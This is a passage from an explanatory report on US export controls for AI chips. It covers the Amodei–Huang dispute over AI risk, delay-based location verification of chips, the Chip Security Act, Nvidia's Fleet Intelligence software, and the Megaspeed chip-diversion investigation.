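Huang did not. Two days later, Trump telephoned him while he was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles and said that slowing down would help China. Huang put the call on speaker and agreed. He called apocalyptic predictions unscientific but didn't adopt Trump's description of AI fears as a hoax. He also praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

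Amodei and Huang then spoke one after the other at Salesforce's conference in San Francisco on 15 September. Amodei compared the industry to a carmaker that has found a fault in its brakes. He said that pacing didn't mean stopping, because people were using only 5 to 10 per cent of the value that existing AI could provide, according to 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*. Huang said that safety was the top priority but also an engineering problem, which companies could solve with enough testing. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that he called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" and said new laws were unnecessary because the market already kept companies in check. He also said that a company that felt out of control should stop and get it right.

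That last remark sounds similar to Amodei's proposal, but Huang would let each company judge for itself when to pause. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. Amodei thinks this commercial pressure makes the risks worse, so he wants outside evaluators and an industry-wide agreement.

A few days later Huang sounded less cautious. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, though he added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. He also put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this estimate with the AI developers' safety frameworks, which treat the risk as uncertain. Even if Huang is right about 2030, his estimate doesn't cover the cyberattacks,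 biological terrorism and economic disruption on Amodei's list.

The two men met again at a White House lunch on 29 September, where AI companies signed a voluntary statement of safety principles. According to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest (recounted in Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*).

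### Why the danger of AI and the value of controls are separate questions

Someone can agree with Anthropic about chips but not about AI risk, or the reverse. Banks supported controls for reasons that didn't depend on runaway AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz shares Amodei's fears and supports export controls, but objects to his adversarial attitude toward China. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could also oppose the controls, believing they make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

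Anthropic nevertheless cites the danger of AI to argue for controls. The argument in its 2025 comment depends on powerful AI arriving soon, because a policy that slows China for a few years is most valuable if those years are decisive. Amodei's nuclear comparison also persuades only people who already accept that AI is as dangerous as a weapon. Even if AI is that dangerous, the comparison doesn't show that controls keep enough chips out of China.

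Amodei also has to explain why he fears a race but wants to win it. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that the two positions "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the US and China being equally matched. The usual reasoning is that a country can give up some of its lead to work on safety if the lead is long, but not if it is only a month. But in its comment to BIS, Anthropic wrote of "winning" and of American "dominance", which gives Chinese leaders a reason to speed up.

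Nvidia, by contrast, argues that fear of AI is unscientific or self-serving. If that is true, the rules Anthropic supports look foolish too, and Nvidia doesn't have to discuss what the Chinese military might do with the chips. Huang's position also has a tension, because he agreed with Trump that the US shouldn't slow down and let China catch up, but selling chips to China also helps it catch up.

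### Supplier, investor and opponent

Both companies would profit from the policies they recommend. Nvidia would sell more chips, while export controls limit the computing power of Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic also needs chips, and complained in its 2025 comment that American developers couldn't get enough of them. Anthropic or its cloud providers might buy the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell in China.

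Supporting export controls has drawbacks for Anthropic too. It annoys an important supplier, and Anthropic has itself been hurt by them. Axios reports that Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 while the company hurried to negotiate.

Nvidia put billions of dollars into a company that lobbies against its sales, but it could easily gain more from Anthropic's growth than it loses from the lobbying. Anthropic is a fast-growing customer that can also run its models on Google's and Amazon's chips. The investment came with a partnership to make Claude and Nvidia's hardware work better together, so it gives Nvidia a better chance of keeping Anthropic's business, as well as a share of any profits. At the time, $10 billion was about sixteen days of Nvidia's revenue.

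The relationship could still give Nvidia some power over what Anthropic says. Nvidia promised "up to" $10 billion, which leaves it room to invest less. Amodei's Davos speech suggests this didn't worry him much. Anthropic also gets Nvidia's chips through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Nvidia would have trouble punishing Anthropic without involving its own largest customers.

Smaller AI companies are more exposed. A start-up that has written all its code for Nvidia's chips may have no other supplier, and when chips are scarce, being further back in the queue can delay it by months. Even very rich customers depend on Nvidia. Anthropic's comment cites Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who said that Elon Musk had begged Huang for more GPUs over dinner. Start-ups may also have noticed that Nvidia complained to the employer of Sam Hammond, a think-tank researcher who criticised its sales to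 China.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia has withheld chips from a customer for supporting export controls, and other companies have their own reasons not to join Anthropic. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf and benefit from looser rules there. But even without a threat from Nvidia, a small company might stay quiet because it worries that criticism could delay its next order.

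## Location verification and remote disabling of chips

When Nvidia and Anthropic argued about chip smuggling in spring 2025, neither could show how many exported chips had ended up where they shouldn't be. That May, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check where their chips are. Nvidia reportedly told congressional staff that this couldn't be done, and it campaigned publicly against "kill switches". By the end of November 2026, it had decided to require some customers to use software that reports where their chips are.

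### Four technologies that the debate confuses

Reporting software runs on a server and sends out data such as the chips' identity, temperature and workload. It may also report a location, but whoever receives the report has to trust the machine that sent it. Location verification checks where a chip is by a technical measurement or a visit, without relying on the owner's word. Remote disabling shuts a chip off from a distance. A backdoor is a hidden way into a chip or its software, which an outsider could use to spy, copy data or shut the machine down.

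| | Does the owner know about it? | Worst likely result of a fault or hack |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting software | Yes, if the seller is honest | Operating data leaks, or false reports pass as true |
| Location verification | Yes | Locations leak, or an honest owner comes under suspicion |
| Remote disabling | Yes, if it works openly | Data centres stop working |
| Secret backdoor | No | Theft of data or models, or a shutdown without warning |

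A chip can report its location without being capable of remote shutdown. Participants in the public debate, particularly Nvidia, often treat these abilities as if one came with the other.

### How a reply time limits distance

Phones find their location from satellites, but data-centre chips have no satellite receivers, and the signals are weak inside large buildings. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* recommends measuring delays instead. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the idea, but independent researchers favour the same method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The method works in four steps.

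1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The server takes half the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The chip can't be further away than that.

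Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the chip itself add delay.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Singapore, which also has a landmark server. If the chip were in Shanghai instead, about 3,800 kilometres away, its reply to the server would take at least 38 milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and the island of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

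| Reply time (milliseconds) | Maximum distance from Singapore (kilometres) | Could the chip be in Hainan? | In Shenzhen? | In Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | No | No | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | No | No | No |
| 24 | 2,400 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 | 3,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A slow reply does not prove where a chip is. A chip that takes 60 milliseconds to reply might be in Shanghai, or in Singapore on a congested network. The server can try again, and if the replies are always slow, someone can check the chip's location in person.

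Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious checker would use that speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres. That still rules out all the Chinese locations in the table.

The method is harder to cheat than one that relies on a machine to report its own location. A different computer near the server could reply quickly, but it couldn't sign the number without the chip's key. If it forwarded the number to a chip in Shanghai, the extra distance would lengthen the reply time. Adding a delay only makes a chip look further away. A cheat would therefore have to obtain the key, or tamper with the signing software or the server.

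### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that such checks would show roughly which country a chip is in, and that this was far more than BIS knows now. That accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not always enough near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. Each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance the server can establish. More servers can help, because each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip has to be where the circles overlap.

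Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, according to Transformer and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The H100 needed no redesign because advanced chips can already use their keys to prove their identity to a remote computer. But a demonstration on a few chips doesn't show how well the method would work on millions of chips across hundreds of networks whose owners may not want it to succeed.

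The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, calls location technologies brittle and untested at scale. It is right that methods relying on the device's own report or on a map of the network are easy to fool. Measuring delays avoids that weakness but still depends on the chip's key and software.

Supporters admit that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that software checks would still deter smugglers from supplying large data centres, because someone would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. How strong that deterrent is depends on the method of cheating. Extracting the keys from thousands of chips one by one would be very expensive, but an exploit for a flaw in their shared software might work on all of them.

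Delay checks also can't locate a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and Transformer reports that smugglers usually act during transit. The IAPS study also considers video inspections, which are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. It suggests using delay checks for all chips and inspections where something looks wrong. If 9,800 of a customer's 10,000 chips replied quickly, for instance, an inspector would only have to find the other 200.

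Delay checks would suit BIS, which has few inspectors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre, concluded in September 2026 that delay checks were also the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. It also estimates that a new requirement for companies to supply information would cost less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes what Nvidia and others would spend on the checks themselves, because the office doesn't count export licence conditions as a new mandate.

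### What the Chip Security Act would require

The *Chip Security Act* has become more flexible since May 2025. The first House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. A July 2025 House draft allowed inspections or company certificates instead, and a version filed in the House that August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year.

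Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the House bill, filed a longer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad, or transferred within a foreign country, must have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it to China or another embargoed country. The department could accept any of the following:

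- regular inspections or stock counts where the customer keeps the chips
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another company the department trusts
- delay checks with a landmark server
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The requirements could differ by region and by company. For example, the department might ask for delay checks in Malaysia and accept written statements from Microsoft in Germany. It could also keep a register of exported chips listing their locations and current users, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information.

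If the bill became law in December 2026, the department would have to report on the options by about July 2027, propose a rule by September and finish it by December 2027. It would then review every year whether to require stronger mechanisms. It could wait until December 2030 to impose any mechanisms chosen in the first review, when today's chips will be several generations old.

The June 2026 text lets the department decide whether the rule will require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or someone tampers with it. The August 2025 version required this. The Commerce Secretary could also waive any requirement after consulting three other departments, but only if the checks overburdened American companies, conflicted with national security, and foreign chips that need no checks were plentiful. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

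Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that limits where a chip works. But the bill leaves the department's other export powers intact, and those might allow it to demand a kill switch as a licence condition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* therefore goes too far in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

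Some supporters of controls think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, points out that inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The department could still choose surprise inspections when it writes the rule. Rehman also blames the longer deadlines on industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), but says this is an assumption.

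The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence package after minimal changes.

### From "can't be done" to a product

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it couldn't meet a requirement to locate its chips, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor, whose report Freedom Bunker relayed. The company reportedly said location checks would need entirely new technology and be easy to fool, and its lobbyists warned that the checks would expose the chips to hackers. One former staffer said a committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

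At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, according to Fortune (2025). They cited American proposals to require tracking, and unnamed American experts who believed the company had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely. The regulators published no proof that the H20 had a backdoor, and the Chinese government had an interest in pushing companies towards domestic chips. But Chinese buyers could hardly ignore the proposals, particularly after the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location verification that month. *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a senior American official then confirmed the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips.

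Nvidia answered both governments in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips had any of these things and argued that they never should. It said that hackers could exploit a built-in switch and that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

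The post's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls, but the government held copies of the keys so it could listen in with legal permission. Researchers found flaws in it, customers didn't want it, and only one commercial phone used it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law.

Nvidia made an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as a phone owner's ability to find a lost phone. The post never directly rejected location verification, though Reuters reported the post as an appeal to Washington not to require it. The exception left Nvidia free to sell tracking as a service. By December, Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in. Freedom Bunker reports that Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature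 privately for months. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

One former staffer accused Nvidia of lying to Congress. The reports of what Nvidia said are second-hand, and not all of the reported claims conflict with its tracking software. Nvidia could honestly have worried about spoofing, since it is easier to build software for a cooperative customer than a check that a smuggler can't fool. The claim that tracking needed entirely new technology is much harder to defend, because the H100 already had the necessary keys and Nvidia soon showed customers a working tool.

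In March 2026, three months after Nvidia confirmed its tool, the SIA still publicly described the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical talks was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions about his account.

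On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's questioning in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The requirement also goes beyond the exception in Nvidia's own blog post, because the software is no longer optional for these customers. Congress looked likely to impose checks anyway, and a company with a working system is well placed to influence what the Commerce Department accepts.

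### Which objections apply to verification

Nvidia's security argument is strong against remote disabling. A switch that can stop thousands of chips is an obvious target for a hostile government, and a software mistake could trigger it. Even without a shutdown command, a system that required every chip to get a new permit each month could stop data centres around the world if the office issuing the permits failed.

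A location check gives an attacker much less power than a remote disabling mechanism would. Someone who broke into the landmark servers could learn where chips are or make false results look genuine. That would be embarrassing and might expose a military customer, but the chips would keep working. The security objection still applies in part, because any extra software can contain faults. The bill partly addresses it by allowing inspections at sites that can't safely connect to an outside server.

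The comparison with the Clipper chip fails for a similar reason. Clipper gave the government a way to read private conversations, whereas a delay check needs only a signature on a random number and doesn't reveal the customer's data or models. Clipper is more useful as a warning that owners of diverted chips will look for ways around a location check. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access.

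Nvidia's examples of what a kill switch could endanger include medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. Huizenga's bill covers only chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and located outside the United States, so most of these examples have little to do with it.

The objection about foreign trust applies to both technologies, but less to verification, because a customer can more easily accept an outsider knowing which country its data centre is in than an outsider being able to shut it down. Beijing complained about tracking as well as disabling, and other governments may dislike American officials keeping a register of their hardware. But the UAE accepted American reporting conditions to get chips, and Nvidia evidently thinks foreign neoclouds will accept its own software.

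According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. Even perfect location checks would achieve little if diversion is that small, but Nvidia's statement covers only what police and reporters have found, and without checks nobody knows how much they have missed.

Nvidia also has some reason to fear that verification would lead to disabling, because the current bill would help the US find a diverted chip but not stop it from working. A shell company that sells its chips to China and then vanishes doesn't care about losing future supplies, and the new owner can refuse to let the chips respond to the landmark servers that check their location. Verification is therefore much better at deterring established companies that want to keep buying chips than at deterring shell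 companies.

Reuters reported that Foster's original plan in 2025 combined tracking with a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae, he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before it could run. This would amount to remote disabling, so Nvidia's objections to that would apply in full. Those objections are a poor reason to reject a separate bill that covers only chip location.

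### What Fleet Intelligence can and can't show

Fleet Intelligence is mainly reporting software. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It can't change anything on the chips, and outsiders can inspect its code for hidden functions. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses the chips' keys to confirm that the chips are genuine and correctly configured, but it doesn't run this check on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

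Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations in BIS audits, or when the requirement for neoclouds will start. A dishonest customer would have to overcome the difficulties described above if the software measures delays to trusted servers, but could probably fool it if it mostly passes on what the customer's network reports.

The tool covers "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs. Nvidia didn't say how many it has sold in total, but xAI's Colossus had twice that number in March 2025. If Nvidia earns $50,000 per GPU, its data-centre sales for the quarter to October 2026 would amount to about two million GPUs, and the tool's coverage would be equivalent to roughly 5 per cent of them. Installation has also been voluntary so far, and smugglers are the least likely to opt in.

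Making the tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds deals with part of this problem. The requirement would have applied to Megaspeed, for example. But Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually goes through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels the chips and ships them on. Nvidia's announcement doesn't extend the requirement to distributors, server makers or ordinary companies that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of these cases.

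Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). At the same hearing, he blamed smuggling on a supply chain too complicated to track, in which chips disappear with "our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. A signed location check could make chips easier to track, because the key stays in the chip however many times it changes hands. Nvidia would then need a record of every chip that should respond, since a missing chip does not respond.

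Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip. BIS therefore needs contracts and customer records to enforce its November 2026 rule on remote access.

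## Who answers for chips that reach restricted buyers

A location check can show that a chip has left the country where it belongs, but not which company is to blame. Under US export rules, blame depends mostly on what each company that handled the chip knew. These rules are hard to apply to Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud at the centre of the scandal around Jensen Huang. Nvidia suspected Megaspeed enough to put it on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, but more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary afterwards.

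### What a seller has to know

Some export rules impose strict liability, so a company can break them even if it didn't know it needed a licence. These rules cover unlicensed shipments of advanced chips to China and unlicensed sales to firms on the Entity List, BIS's trade blacklist. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) explains that what the seller knew affects only the penalty.

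Diverted chips usually go first to a buyer in a third country, where the sale is legal. The seller is then liable only if it had "knowledge" that the chips would go on to a restricted buyer. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness if the company ignored the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The government still has to show what people inside the company knew or avoided knowing.

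BIS publishes a list of red flags, such as a customer who is evasive about how it will use the goods or an order that doesn't fit the customer's business. A seller who sees one has to resolve it before shipping. In September 2025 BIS made it a red flag for a blacklisted firm to own a large minority stake in a foreign customer or share board members with it, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025). The same rule extended the blacklist to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November BIS suspended the rule for a year, according to a Federal Register (2025) notice.

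Each company in the supply chain answers for its own sale and its own knowledge.

| Company | What it can usually see | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its direct buyers, and what they report about later ones | Check buyers and resolve red flags |
| Server maker | The buyer, the delivery address and the serial numbers | The same, plus any licence for the finished server |
| Distributor | The next buyer | The same when it resells |
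| Data-centre operator | Who rents the chips | Get a licence before renting above the limit to Chinese companies |

The operator's duty is the newest. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told honest operators that they didn't have to stop using their chips. Since November, a seller has had to warn buyers that some later uses need BIS's permission. It must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them indirectly. National Law Review calls this "know thy customer's customer".

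A 2025 deal shows how much the earlier rules allowed. The server maker Aivres sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat already had a client for them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* says the racks went to China, but export lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was legal, which fits a rental in Indonesia much better than a shipment to China. The racks provide about 83 million points of computing power, nearly seven times the amount that now requires a licence.

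A wilful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. A Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips faces that penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a deal and take away a company's right to export. The maximum fine on an $800 million deal would be $1.6 billion, or about thirty hours of Nvidia's revenue. Losing the right to export would hurt Nvidia far more, but officials would hesitate to do that to the country's main supplier of AI chips.

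### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the computing power China got from legal purchases and its own factories. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

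These figures imply a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total on the median estimate, and from a fifth to more than half across the range of estimates. Some of the "missing" chips may never have gone to China. Even so, the documented count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's October 2026 statement that the diversion uncovered so far was insignificant.

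Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors accused three people tied to the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $510 million to China. The Justice Department says a front company in South-East Asia bought servers worth $2.5 billion and became one of Supermicro's 15 largest customers, according to Fortune (2026).

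A smaller case in Houston involves about 7,000 chips, or roughly 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. Two defendants pleaded not guilty. According to The Wire China, Nvidia can now legally sell some of the same chips to China. In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, one of whom worked for Nvidia, in a case involving 74 servers with Blackwell chips, worth nearly $40 million.

The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas but doesn't regard the company as a target, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

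### Megaspeed's purchases and Nvidia's ban

Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road created an offshore unit in Singapore, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China (UA.News, *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*). But Megaspeed's largest customer was Alibaba. An Alibaba subsidiary, Apex, also lent it money in 2024, and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business as security (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

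By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs, according to customs data cited by Crypto News Navigator. More than half came from the Blackwell line. At the time, companies generally believed they could legally buy such chips for a Malaysian data centre and rent them to Alibaba. The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company denies this, and no one has publicly proved it.

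The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the joint Commerce and Justice statement summarised in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia banned sales to Megaspeed the same month.

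Jensen Huang later told senators that computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect all of them, according to the Associated Press's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then imposed the ban.

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments at that point, but shipping records show the $800 million worth of hardware arriving at Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, Malaysian records for November show at least 17,544 GB300s worth about $787 million. So nearly all of the hardware seems to have arrived in that month.

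The chips may have come from server makers filling older orders, but Nvidia has not explained the deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has also argued that the Commerce Department allowed it to ship to Megaspeed. That could be a good legal defence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that shipments had stopped.

According to Bloomberg, Teter also gave a different reason for the break. Around August 2026, he told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped dealing with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began in October 2025, four months after the ban. In November 2026, Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner.

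### The gap of 50,000 chips

Nvidia visited 12 data centres across three countries that were used by Megaspeed and owned by eight companies. It sent BIS the results of its stock checks, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's total with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out about 50,000 chips, worth billions of dollars. That would be over a third of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs, if both figures cover the same period.

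Nvidia replied in December that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It wouldn't say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data-centre owners told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's hardware.

The gap doesn't prove diversion, because chips can wait in a warehouse until a data centre has enough power, and customs records may count a chip twice if it crosses two borders. But Nvidia had declared every chip accounted for without looking for all the chips it should have, so its first inspection is weak evidence of whether Megaspeed diverted any.

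### Teter's contact with Commerce officials

In the summer of 2025, Singapore police questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country. She contacted Jensen Huang, who testified that he spoke to Teter and believed Teter then approached the Commerce Department. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, Teter called Jeff Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the agency was involved in her detention. It was not. The sources didn't know whether Teter asked for anything else.

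In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval. The sources said this restriction applied to no other company. Superiors also told staff not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications. Teter asked to meet one of the employees, and when the employee declined, Teter objected that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. Staff forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them to continue handling the case according to the rules.

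In late 2025, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on the case. Some Justice officials worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia "had tainted the investigation", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The departments said only, in a joint statement, that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation. Justice normally joins a BIS case that becomes criminal, so its involvement alone is not suspicious.

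Commerce denies that Kessler ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia says Teter was offering information to help stop illegal shipments.

If the anonymous accounts are accurate, Nvidia had remarkable access to officials investigating its customer, and those officials faced new restrictions soon afterwards. But no public evidence shows that Teter asked for the restrictions, and the trade truce with China gave the administration another reason to go slowly. House Democrats opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Nvidia had influenced the case.

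### The blacklisting and the Shanghai rack

BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It will normally refuse licences to supply them, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Chris McGuire, the former White House official, made the opposite complaint, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He objected that BIS had left out a provision covering foreign-made goods, so chips made in Taiwan might still legally reach Megaspeed. The new licence requirements for Singapore and Malaysia may close much of that gap.

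A few days later, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company had pledged a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). The rack's serial number led to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. Gigabyte said it had legally shipped the 72-chip rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)).

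The rack is good evidence that Blackwell chips reached China, but much weaker evidence of Megaspeed's involvement. Documents connect the Shanghai facility to Alice Huang, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there, and Gigabyte hasn't named its customer.

### What Huang said in 2025 and in December 2026

Huang said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times report in The Business Times. He told House members that the systems were too big to move easily between countries and that a smuggler would lose access to Nvidia's repairs and spare parts. He also told reporters that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a backpack. That is true, but freight companies routinely move heavier loads, and one defendant in the Taiwanese case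 had asked for a forklift.

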